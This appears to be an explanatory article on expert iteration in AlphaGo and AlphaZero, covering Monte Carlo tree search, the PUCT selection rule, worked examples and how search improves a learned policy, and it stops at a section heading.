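# Expert iteration in AlphaGo and AlphaZero: how search and a learned evaluation improve each other

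## Search, evaluation and the idea of expert iteration

Expert iteration is a method for training a neural network to make decisions, best known from programs that play board games. The network guides a search through possible future moves towards the promising ones, and the search, which is slower and more thorough, picks better moves than the network would alone. The network is then trained to match the search's choices, and the improved network guides the next round of search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named the method and tested it on the board game Hex. In the same year, DeepMind used the method in AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go, and then in AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Both programs reached superhuman strength without training on human games.

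### Game trees and evaluation functions

Chess and Go have no dice or hidden cards, so in principle a computer could solve them by brute force. It would build a game tree that begins at the starting position and branches for every legal move, until every line ends in a finished game. Each finished game scores +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The computer would then work backwards from these scores. At each earlier position, it would assume that whichever player is to move picks the move with the best score for their side, and give the position that score. This procedure is called minimax, and a complete run would give every position its value under perfect play.

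No computer can search every line of play in chess or Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. A tree with b moves per position and d moves per game holds about bᵈ lines of play, or roughly 10¹²³ for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go. A program can reduce the depth of the tree by stopping early and using an estimate of the result in place of everything below that point. It can reduce the breadth by examining only the moves that look likely to be good.

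Stopping a search early requires an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without playing the game out. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the combination of search and evaluation from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Each part makes up for weaknesses in the other. If a program could evaluate positions perfectly, it would need to look only one move ahead, and if it could search to the end of the game, it would need no evaluation function. Real programs can do neither, so they search as far as time allows and evaluate the positions they reach. For decades, experts wrote most of the evaluation function in chess programs by hand.

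### Policies, values and policy iteration

A policy gives a probability for each legal move in a position. A value is the expected result of the game from a position, between −1 and +1, and it depends on how both sides play from there.

Under perfect play by both sides the value is v⋆(s), where s is the position. In a finished game v⋆ is the result, and everywhere else it is the best that the player to move can reach:

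v⋆(s) = the maximum, over legal moves a, of −v⋆(position after a)

The minus sign is there because a good position for the opponent is a bad one for the player who just moved. If both sides instead choose their moves according to some policy p, the value is vᵖ(s), the average result of the games that follow.

A position's value under perfect play, v⋆, can differ greatly from its value under the play of particular players. In chess, a king, bishop and knight can force checkmate against a lone king from nearly every starting position, so v⋆ for the stronger side is +1. But the mate is long and requires exact play, and beginners usually fail to find it before the rules declare a draw, so the value under their play is close to 0. A program that learns from finished games, even a strong one, learns the value under the play of whoever produced those games.

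In self-play, the program generates games by playing both sides. Its value estimates therefore reflect its own play and go out of date as that play improves.

Policy iteration is the classical way to handle this. It alternates between evaluating the current policy, by estimating its value function, and using those values to improve the policy. Suppose a policy tosses a coin between two moves, and it wins 60 percent of the games played out after the first move and 40 percent of those after the second. The improved policy always plays the first move. That changes the values of all the positions that lead there, so the evaluation has to be repeated.

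For a single decision-maker with exact values, each round of evaluation and improvement produces a policy at least as good as the last one in every position, and the policy stops improving only when it is optimal. Self-play in Go meets neither condition, because the opponent changes whenever the policy does and Go has too many positions to store a value for each in a table. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues point out in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, their 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, that large problems require approximation both in evaluating the policy and in representing its improvement. With these approximations, the guarantee no longer holds.

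### How programs learned from search before 2016

The idea that a search can correct an evaluation function is almost as old as machine learning. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that scored positions with a weighted sum of features, such as mobility, and looked at least three moves ahead, or further when captures were pending. After each move, the program compared the score it had saved for its previous position with the score that look-ahead now carried back from deeper in the tree. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the earlier score had probably been too low, so the program shifted weight towards the features that had counted in favour of the position and away from those that had counted against it. Samuel wanted the immediate score of a position to match the score at the end of the most likely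 line of play. He noted that if the match were perfect, the program would in effect always be looking ahead to the end of the game.

Samuel also had the program save positions together with their searched scores. When a later search reached a saved position three moves ahead, it used the saved score, which already included three more moves of look-ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, the program played like a better-than-average novice.

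For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After a set number of failures, usually three, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's scoring to get it out of a dead end. The program could not adjust the weight of the piece-advantage term. Samuel fixed its sign himself, because with the sign reversed the program would learn to play increasingly good give-away checkers. He regarded that sign as part of the definition of the task. He reported that a program could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote it, though this is little evidence of how it would compare with master players.

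TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. It learned by temporal differences. Training moved the evaluation of each position towards that of the next position in the game, so over many games the final results came to influence the evaluations of earlier positions. Silver and colleagues credit this approach with superhuman play in backgammon. However, the training targets came from the next position in play rather than from a deep search.

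Two later chess programs, KnightCap and Meep, again used deep search to train their evaluations. Both used alpha-beta search, a faster form of minimax that skips branches which cannot affect the result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the AlphaZero paper, summarises both programs. KnightCap used TD-leaf, which adjusts the evaluation of the position at the end of the best line found by the search, because the program chose its move using that position's score. KnightCap started with piece values set by hand and reached human master level after training against a strong computer opponent. Meep used TreeStrap, which updates the evaluation at every position in the search tree, so a single search yields many corrections. It started from random weights, trained by self-play, and won 13 of 15 games against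 human international masters.

In these programs, the search already used the evaluation and the evaluation learned from the search, but none of them had a learned policy. Alpha-beta search with hand-written refinements still determined which moves to focus on. In 2014, Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues trained a policy network for Atari video games to predict the moves chosen by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows its tree one simulation at a time and spends more simulations on promising moves. According to Anthony and colleagues, the network performed much worse than the search even with 800,000 examples. Guo's group never used it to guide the search.

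### AlphaGo in 2016

Go is a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Many researchers thought it was infeasible to build a usable evaluation function for Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues presented in 2016, learned one in a series of training stages.

In the first stage, the team trained a 13-layer policy network to imitate human players by predicting their moves in 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server. On positions it had not seen, the network predicted the human move 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier result from another group.

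A copy of this network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Here the training signal was the outcome z, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the method was policy gradient:

change in weights ∝ z × gradient of log p(a|s)

Training makes every move by the winner more likely and every move by the loser less likely, whether or not the move was good. Over enough games, the errors average out. The resulting network won more than 80 percent of its games against the network it started from. Without search, it also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

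The third stage produced the evaluation function, a value network that predicts the result of a game from a position. The team first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network could match positions to remembered games instead of learning to evaluate them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy network play itself 30 million times and took a single position from each game, which gave errors of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new games. The resulting network estimates the value of a position when the policy network plays both sides. Silver and colleagues say they would have preferred to estimate v⋆, the value under perfect play, and used the value under their strongest policy as a substitute.

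AlphaGo used search only after training, when it played matches. Its MCTS used a policy network to propose moves and the value network to score positions, averaging that score with the result of a quick playout by a much smaller and faster policy. Of the two policy networks, the one trained to imitate human players was better at proposing moves for the search, although it was the weaker player. The team guessed that this was because people consider a varied range of good moves, whereas training on game outcomes concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0.

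In this design, the results of the search were not used to train the networks. The first policy network learned from human games, and self-play turned it into a stronger one. The stronger network produced games for training the value network, and the search used the results of this training. When the search looked deeper and overruled a bad proposal from the policy network, the correction affected only that move, and the network would make the same bad proposal the next time the position arose. Samuel's program had been ahead of AlphaGo in this respect, because it used deeper search to adjust its weights.

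The version of AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016 began to use search in training. Silver and colleagues disclosed in the AlphaGo Zero paper that they had trained its value network on fast games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, and had repeated the procedure several times. They call this a first step towards AlphaGo Zero's algorithm. The only changes they list for the policy network are a larger size and longer training, so it still did not learn from the moves the search chose.

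### The expert iteration algorithm

Anthony and colleagues came to the problem from imitation learning, in which an apprentice learns to copy an expert. Imitation learns quickly and reliably, but somebody has to supply the expert, and a good copy is only about as strong as the original. Their addition was a step that rebuilds the expert out of the apprentice after each round of copying. In plain pseudocode:

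```
apprentice = an initial policy
expert     = tree search guided by the apprentice

repeat:
    positions  = positions from games the apprentice plays against itself
    targets    = the expert's choice of move in each of those positions
    apprentice = a network trained to predict the targets
    expert     = tree search guided by the new apprentice
```

The last line lets the expert keep improving. The same search procedure, given the same number of simulations, starts from better proposals and so finds better moves, which the next apprentice copies. Without that line, the method is ordinary imitation of a fixed expert, and progress ends once the apprentice has caught up.

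The expert, a search, finds strong continuations from one position at a time. This takes a great deal of computation, and the results apply only to that position. The apprentice, a neural network, generalises the expert's choices to positions that no search has examined, and it runs fast enough for the next search to use it throughout the tree. Because the search is slower than the network by orders of magnitude, producing the expert's training targets takes up most of the running time.

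The pace of learning depends on how much better the expert plays than the apprentice that guides it, and on how closely the next apprentice matches the expert. The expert's advantage limits how much the next apprentice can gain by copying it. Learning stalls if the search doesn't improve on the network's first choice, or if the network is too small to learn the search's choices.

Expert iteration is related to policy iteration, with tree search used to improve the policy. Anthony and colleagues note that a simpler expert, which plays out sample games after each candidate move without building a tree, yields a version of policy iteration. The expert also need not be MCTS; they list alpha-beta and greedy search as alternatives.

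The title of their paper refers to dual-process theory in psychology, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thought (System 1) from slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). They compare the network to System 1 and the search to System 2. A chess student uses intuition to choose which lines to analyse, and the analysis improves that intuition, which makes later analysis more productive. Policy-gradient training, as in AlphaGo's second stage, has only the fast part, so the network must discover good plans as well as generalise them. The comparison explains the design well, but it isn't evidence that people learn this way, and the Hex results don't depend on it.

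DeepMind developed the same algorithm independently for AlphaGo Zero, as Anthony and colleagues note. They write that their first version, which had a policy network but no value network, came out after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper was published. Silver and colleagues describe the algorithm differently, as approximate policy iteration in which MCTS both improves and evaluates the policy. In *AlphaGo Zero*, a post for general readers, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe a repeated cycle in which training updates the network and the program then recombines it with the search.

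In AlphaGo Zero, the search plays the training games, so the value network learns the expected result under the expert's play. Anthony's group did not have enough compute to play that many games with search. They instead trained their value network on games that the apprentice finished without search, and accepted the apprentice's value as an approximation to the expert's.

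## How the network guides the search

Before each move, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero run a Monte Carlo tree search, which is a series of simulations starting from the current position. Each simulation follows one line of play through the positions examined so far, adds a new position at the end, has the network evaluate it, and updates the record of every move along the line. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. AlphaZero ran 800, which took 40 milliseconds in chess and 200 in Go.

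### What the tree stores

Each node of the tree is a position, and each edge is a legal move from one position to the next. The position on the board is the root. For every edge, meaning move a in position s, the program stores three main numbers:

- P(s, a), the prior, is the probability that the network's policy gives the move. The network supplies it once, when s enters the tree.
- N(s, a), the visit count, is the number of simulations that have passed through the edge.
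- Q(s, a), the mean value, is the average evaluation from those simulations, from the point of view of the player making the move.

The program also keeps a running total of the evaluations, W, and divides it by N to get Q.

### One simulation

A simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program picks the move with the highest score under the rule described below, goes to the resulting position, and repeats this until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated, called the leaf.

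The program then expands the leaf by creating an edge for each legal move, with N, W and Q set to 0. A single pass through the network gives the move probabilities, which become the priors of the new edges, and the value v of the position. If the game is over at the leaf, the program uses the game's actual result instead of v.

In the last step, backup, the program goes back up the line to the root, adding 1 to N and the evaluation to W on every edge. The evaluation must change sign at each step, as in the formula for v⋆, because the network scores a position for the player to move. Suppose a simulation ends three moves below the root, in a position with v = +0.6. The edge leading into this position receives −0.6, the edge above it +0.6 and the edge at the root −0.6. In general, the kth edge up from the leaf receives (−1)ᵏv.

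With the signs set this way, the same selection rule works for both players, since each picks moves with a high Q from their own side. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues write the update as adding v and leave the change of side implicit. Without that change, the search would treat the opponent as choosing moves that help the player.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the same four steps for MuZero, a later DeepMind program that searches with a learned model instead of coded rules. Two move orders can lead to the same position, and a program could merge the two nodes. Most MuZero-style programs keep them separate, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, because a plain tree simplifies backup and keeps the visit counts consistent.

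AlphaGo Zero runs many simulations in parallel for speed and sends leaves to the network in batches of eight. Parallel simulations would tend to choose the same line, so the program counts each unfinished simulation as a loss, called a "virtual loss", which steers the others elsewhere until the real value arrives. AlphaGo Zero also rotates or reflects the board at random before each evaluation, since the rules of Go are the same in every orientation. AlphaZero omits this step because chess and shogi lack that symmetry.

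### The selection rule

At each position, the program chooses the move with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s, a))

where "total visits" is the sum of N over all the moves in that position and c is a constant. The rule is a variant of PUCT, which *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) traces to a 2011 paper by Rosin.

Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves worth exploring further. It is proportional to the prior, so the search first tries the moves the network rates highest. Dividing by 1 + N shrinks a move's bonus each time the search visits it. The square root grows with the total visits to the position, which raises the bonus of every move the search passes over. A larger c gives the bonus more weight relative to Q, so the search spreads its visits more widely. *Chess AI* (2021)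 describes the sum of Q and the bonus as an optimistic estimate of a move's value.

The network's prior probability for a move, P, matters most early in the search. If almost all of n visits have gone to one move, its exploration bonus is about c·P/√n, where c is a constant. This bonus approaches zero as n grows, so the choice increasingly depends on Q, the average value the search has found for each move.

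AlphaGo Zero keeps c constant. In AlphaZero it grows slowly as the search goes on, as *AlphaViT* (2024), a paper on a program that plays several board games, points out. *Chess AI* gives the formula:

c = c_init + log((1 + n + c_base) / c_base)

where n is the number of visits to the position. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* uses 19,652 for c_base and 2.5 for c_init. With those settings, the logarithm adds only 0.04 after 800 visits but 3.9 after a million, so c barely moves during a training search and more than doubles in a very long one.

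### Eight simulations worked through

In this example, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The constant c is 1.5, and unvisited moves have Q = 0. For simplicity, every simulation through A returns a value of 0, every one through B returns +0.4, and every one through C returns −0.2, from the point of view of the player choosing the move.

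| Simulation | Total visits before it | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move chosen | Visits after it (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.300 | B | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.530 | 0.718 | 0.424 | B | 1, 2, 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.650 | 0.660 | 0.520 | B | 1, 3, 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.600 | A | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.559 | 0.652 | 0.671 | C | 2, 3, 1 |
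| 7 | 6 | 0.612 | 0.676 | 0.167 | B | 2, 4, 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.661 | 0.638 | 0.197 | A | 3, 4, 1 |

In the first simulation no moves have been visited, so every bonus is zero and the program breaks the tie by choosing A, which has the highest prior. That visit halves A's bonus, and B then has the highest score. In simulation 3, for example, B's score is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.3 × √2 / 2 = 0.718. By simulation 5, three visits have reduced B's bonus enough that the program chooses A again. The program first tries C in simulation 6, where it gets a poor value, and C's score falls far below the others.

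After eight simulations B has four visits and A has three, although the network gave A a probability of 0.5 and B only 0.3. If the values stayed fixed for 800 simulations, B would receive about 92 percent of the visits. In a real search the values change, because the second visit to B goes a move deeper and evaluates one of the opponent's replies, and later visits go deeper still. A strong reply would lower B's Q and shift visits back to A.

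The choice of Q = 0 for unvisited moves affects how soon the search tries them. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* counts an unvisited move as a loss, with Q = −1. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, all eight simulations would go to A, and the search would first visit B on the ninth. With that paper's larger constant of 2.5, the search would visit B sooner.

### From visit counts to a search policy

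When the simulations are finished, the program turns the visit counts at the root into the search policy π:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / (the sum of N(b)^(1/τ) over all legal moves b)

The parameter τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, π is each move's share of the visits, which in the example is (0.375, 0.5, 0.125). Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences. At τ = 0.5 the program squares the counts before dividing, which gives (0.346, 0.615, 0.038), and as τ approaches zero all the probability goes to the most visited move. In training games, AlphaZero picks moves in proportion to their visit counts to add variety, and in matches it plays the most visited move. After each move, it keeps the part of the tree below the move it played as the start of the next search and discards the rest.

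The search ranks moves by visits rather than by Q, its estimate of each move's value, because a Q may rest on a single evaluation, and one mistaken evaluation could put a bad move first. A move collects many visits only if its Q stays high while the search examines the replies. π usually selects much stronger moves than the network's own p, for reasons explained in the next section.

### Breadth and depth

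Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes that the network's policy output controls the breadth of the search tree and its value output controls the depth.

Go has about 250 legal moves, so 1,600 simulations spread evenly would give each first move six or seven visits, too few to try even a tenth of the opponent's replies. If the policy instead put nearly all its probability on five moves in each position, those moves would lead to only 780 positions within four moves of the root, and 1,600 simulations could cover all of them and start on the fifth move. Real priors are less tidy, but they also let the search go deeper by concentrating it on fewer moves.

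Before programs had a policy to guide them, the usual selection rule was UCT:

Q(s, a) + c · √(log(total visits) / N(s, a))

This bonus depends only on how often the search has tried each move. An unvisited move (N = 0) has an unlimited bonus, so the program must try every legal move once before repeating any. In Go, that would take about the first 250 visits to every position in the tree.

The network's value estimate limits the depth of the search by letting each simulation stop at the leaf instead of playing on to the end of the game, which in Go can take more than a hundred further moves.

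Neither limit is absolute. The program never deletes a legal move, and the tree keeps growing deeper along lines that look good. But a low prior can delay a move for a long time. Suppose the best move found so far has a Q of 0.4 and the network gives another move a prior of 0.001. With c at 1.5, that other move's bonus is 0.0015 × √(total visits), which does not reach 0.4 until the position has had about 71,000 visits. A training search of 800 simulations would never try it. If the move wins, the search will miss it because the network gave it such a low prior. Only the random noise that DeepMind adds to the priors at the root during training gives such a move a chance there.

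### Playouts and value networks

The name "Monte Carlo" comes from the search's random playouts, which AlphaZero does not use. In the classical version, a simulation that reaches a leaf plays on to the end of the game, choosing moves at random or with a fast, crude policy, and backs up the result. One playout gives little information about a position, but the average over thousands can be informative. However, that average estimates the position's value under the playout policy, which may play badly for both sides.

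AlphaGo's mixture of value network and playout gave a leaf s the evaluation

V(s) = (1 − λ) · v(s) + λ · z

where v(s) is the value network's estimate, z the result of one fast playout, and λ the weight on the playout. The playout policy needed only 2 microseconds per move, against 3 milliseconds for the full policy network, but it predicted the human move just 24.2 percent of the time, less than half as often. Silver and colleagues found that the value network was consistently more accurate than averages of 100 playouts by this fast policy. A single evaluation also came close to the accuracy of playouts by their strongest policy network, with 15,000 times less computation.

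AlphaGo played best when it gave the value network and playouts equal weight (λ = 0.5), winning at least 95 percent of its games against versions that used only one of them. The value network alone was still enough to beat every other Go program. The team suggested that the two methods complement each other because the value network approximates the results of games between strong players, while a playout gives an exact score for a game between weaker ones.

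DeepMind dropped playouts in AlphaGo Zero a year later, so in 2016 they seem to have helped by making up for gaps in that version's value network. The evidence is indirect. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that still used playouts, by 89 games to 11, but Master also started from human games and used hand-written input features, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of dropping playouts.

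### Adding a policy network in Hex

The cleanest measurement of what a policy adds to a search comes from Anthony's group and the game of Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. Their program kept the UCT rule and added a term for the network's policy p:

UCT score + w · p(a|s) / (1 + N(s, a))

They set the weight w to 100 after tuning. That size makes sense because a search of 10,000 simulations on their 9 × 9 board gives each first move a little over 100 visits on average. The term dominates while a move has few visits and shrinks to about p by the hundredth visit. Unlike AlphaZero's bonus, it does not include the square root of the total visits, so it does not grow for a neglected move as the search goes on. The UCT part handles exploration and guarantees each root move at least one visit, so the apprentice never completely disregards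 a move.

Anthony and colleagues first trained a network to imitate a plain search with random playouts. The network played about as well as that search without any look-ahead, winning 87 of 162 games against it. They then used the network's policy to guide the same kind of search, and the guided search won 97 percent of its games against the plain one.

Consulting the network made the search about twice as slow, but the extra computing time explains at most a small part of the gain. Plain search with double the number of simulations won only 56 percent of games against the original, a lead of roughly 40 Elo points. The network-guided search's 97 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of roughly 600 points. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

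The result also shows that a network can help a search that is at least as strong as the network itself, since this network learned only from earlier searches of the same kind. However, the baseline search was weak because its playouts were uniformly random. A search that already had good hand-written rules for choosing moves would probably have gained less.

In a later version, the group added a value output to the network. The search combined this output's estimate with the playout result, as AlphaGo's did, and the guided search improved again.

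### Fewer positions than Stockfish

AlphaZero searched far fewer positions than conventional chess programs. It examined about 80 thousand positions per second, while Stockfish, the alpha-beta program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, examined 70 million. In shogi, AlphaZero examined 40 thousand per second and the champion program Elmo examined 35 million. Both opponents examined about 875 times as many positions as AlphaZero, yet in 100-game matches at one minute per move, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo.

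AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching far fewer positions, which Silver and colleagues attribute to the network concentrating the search on the most promising lines. The number of positions is a poor guide to how much computation each program used, and so to its efficiency, because a pass through a deep network takes far more computation than Stockfish's evaluation, which was a weighted sum of hand-written features. The hardware also differed, with AlphaZero running on four of Google's specialised AI chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads. Stockfish also searched selectively, using rules its programmers had written for ordering moves, cutting off lines that looked hopeless and searching checks more deeply. AlphaZero uses its learned priors to decide where to search.

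The two programs also combine evaluations differently. Alpha-beta search returns the score of the best line, whereas AlphaZero's Q averages all the evaluations the search has made below a move. Suppose a player can choose among 30 positions that are each worth 0, and the evaluation makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. A minimax search would report the highest score, about +0.2, while the average of all 30 will typically be within 0.02 of the true value. Silver and colleagues give this averaging as a possible reason why a neural network, which can make odd mistakes, works well with MCTS.

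Averaging can also overrate a move. If the opponent has one winning reply among 30, the average stays too high until the selection rule has sent most of the visits to that reply. Older chess programs that used MCTS without a strong network were much weaker than alpha-beta programs. With its network, AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo did, and Silver and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt the common belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess and shogi.

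## Why the search's choice is better than the network's

Expert iteration depends on the search playing better than the network that guides it, and in AlphaGo Zero the difference was very large. Silver and colleagues entered the trained network in a tournament both with and without search, at five seconds per move. The program reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it played the move with the highest probability under the network's policy.

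### What a gap of 2,130 points means

When two players are d Elo points apart, the stronger one wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 400 points gives the stronger player a 91 percent chance of winning. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so a gap of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to one. Nobody played enough games to observe such odds. The rating depends on results against players of intermediate strength, and Silver and colleagues warn that self-play alone makes Elo ratings unrealistically high. They included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation to tie the scale to human play.

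The network played well even without search. Its rating was within 90 Elo points of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, which searched using 176 graphics processors.

The gap in training was probably smaller than 2,130 points, because AlphaGo Zero's network learned to copy moves from searches that took about 0.4 seconds rather than five, and a longer search plays better.

### What the search maximises

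Looking ahead gives better estimates of what each move is worth. It is less obvious why the visit counts, which only record how the search spent its time, should form a good policy. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found an answer. They showed that the visit counts approximate the policy y that maximises

Σ y(a) · q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

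Here Σ is a sum over the legal moves, q(a) is the search's current value for move a, and P is the network's prior. The first term is the expected value of choosing a move according to y. The second is a penalty for leaving the prior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

KL(P, y) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / y(a))

It is zero when y equals P and grows without limit as y(a) approaches zero for any move a with a positive prior. The best policy therefore never rules out such a move completely.

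The weight of the penalty is

λ = c · √N / (k + N)

where N is the number of simulations through the position, k is the number of legal moves and c is the constant from the selection rule. The policy that maximises the objective is

y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − q(a))

with α set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The link to the search comes from the selection rule. Take each move's share of the visits, counting one extra visit for every move so that no share is zero. The exploration bonus then equals λ · P(a) divided by that share, and a move's total score is

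q(a) + λ · P(a) / share(a)

This score is also the rate at which the objective rises as y(a) increases, calculated with the visit share in place of y(a). Each simulation therefore goes to the move where extra probability would raise the objective most. The visit lowers that move's bonus, so over many simulations the scores move closer together. Setting them all equal to α and solving for the share gives the formula for y(a). AlphaZero's designers wrote their selection rule by hand, independently of the policy optimisation research that uses such objectives.

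The earlier example had three moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, +0.4 and −0.2. With c = 1.5 and eight simulations, λ is 1.5 × √8 / 11 = 0.386, and the probabilities add up to 1 when α is about 0.599. This gives

- A: 0.386 × 0.5 / 0.599 = 0.32
- B: 0.386 × 0.3 / 0.199 = 0.58
- C: 0.386 × 0.2 / 0.799 = 0.10

The search's visit shares were 0.375, 0.5 and 0.125, which is close to the exact solution for so few simulations. The expected value is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08 under the prior, 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.175 under the visit shares, and about 0.21 under the exact solution.

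The exact solution's expected value, as measured by q, is never lower than the prior's. The prior has no penalty, so any policy that scores higher on the whole objective must have a higher expected value to offset its own penalty. The visit shares only approximate the exact solution, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

As the search goes on, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so q counts for more relative to the prior. After 800 simulations, λ is 0.053, B has about 92 percent of the probability, and the expected value is 0.36 out of a possible 0.4.

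### Improving the policy throughout the tree

So far the values q have been fixed numbers. In a real search they depend on how both players continue, and the search improves those continuations too. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives a small one-player example. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, where left gives −3 and right gives 2. The prior gives left and right equal probability at both choices.

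If the player keeps choosing at random at the second point, going right is worth −0.5 on average, so a one-step improvement would pick left at the start. Frankston and Howard's search, with 1,003 simulations, first improves the second choice, putting 99.6 percent of the probability on the move that earns the reward of 2. This raises the value of going right to 1.98. The policy at the start then gives going right, the better move, a probability of 98.4 percent.

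Frankston and Howard's program calculates the exact solution of Grill's objective at every position in the tree, from the leaves upwards. It allocates simulations in proportion to the prior instead of using AlphaZero's selection rule. The search is less focused but much faster, because the program can send all positions at one depth to the network together. They report that in Connect-4, Othello and Dots-and-Boxes, networks trained this way matched those trained with the usual search in about a third of the time. In these small games, at least, the improvement doesn't depend on AlphaZero's selection rule.

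Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) state the general result in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*. If a program can change its policy only in a limited set of positions, and knows the true value of its current policy wherever play leaves that set, then finding the best play within the set is at least as good as improving a single move and continuing with the current policy.

Experiments in Hex indicate roughly how much the tree adds in practice. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) compared several networks with and without search at 800 simulations per move. One search adapted only the first move of each simulation and drew the later moves from the network's fixed policy. The other, AlphaZero's tree search, adapted its choices at every position. The table shows how many Elo points each search added to the network.

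| Network | Search with a fixed policy after the first move | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 board, early in training | 335 | 481 |
| 9 × 9 board, halfway | 153 | 244 |
| 9 × 9 board, end of training | 125 | 171 |
| 13 × 13 board, end of a separate training run | 161 | 269 |

On these networks, the simpler search achieved between 60 and 73 percent of the tree search's gain, so most of that gain came from checking the consequences of the first move. The rest came from improving the play that follows. The difference between the searches mattered more when the group used them as experts in training. The tree search's advantage compounded over many rounds, and it produced clearly stronger networks.

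The gain on the 9 × 9 board also fell by almost two thirds during training. Expert iteration should produce this decline if the network learns what the search can find, but a small board may also leave less to discover. The tournament also understates the gaps, because the players started from every legal first move and many of these give one side a large advantage. AlphaGo Zero's gap of 2,130 points after 40 days of training suggests that, in Go, its network was still far from learning everything a five-second search could find.

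### When the evaluation is wrong

All of these calculations take q as given. Suppose that B is really worth −0.4, because the opponent has a strong reply that the network's evaluation misses, while the values of A and C are correct. The true expected value of the prior is then

0.3 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.16

and that of the visit shares is

0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.125 × (−0.2) = −0.225

The search has made the policy worse, although the expected result rose from 0.08 to 0.175 by the search's own value estimates. More simulations do more harm if they repeat the same error. After 800 simulations, 92 percent of the visits are on B, and the true expected value is about −0.37.

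Reinforcement learning researchers have separate terms for the two kinds of gain. Greedification is a step that raises the expected value according to the program's own evaluation. A policy improvement, strictly defined, raises the true value in at least one position and lowers it in none. Oren and colleagues explain that greedification guarantees a policy improvement only if the evaluation is exact, which is the same condition as in policy iteration.

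A real search can correct the error in the example, because later simulations through B evaluate positions further along the line. Suppose the search reaches the opponent's strong reply on the ninth simulation, and every visit to B from then on returns −0.4. The first such visit lowers B's average from 0.4 to 0.24, and the next simulation goes to A. After 800 simulations, A has about 91 percent of the visits. The true expected value is then about −0.03, well above the prior's −0.16.

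The search corrects the network most reliably when simulations reach finished positions, because the program scores those by the rules and not with the network. Near the end of a game, many simulations get that far, and the search comes close to exact calculation. Early in a game of Go, none do, so the search can only replace the network's evaluation of the current position with the network's evaluations of later ones.

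Searching ahead still helps when the later positions are easier to judge, for example after a series of captures is over, but not if the network makes the same mistake in those positions too. A network that wrongly evaluates a large group of stones as safe may keep doing so until the opponent is about to capture it, and some attacks on Go programs exploit errors that even deep search doesn't correct.

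### Why a short search can make the policy worse

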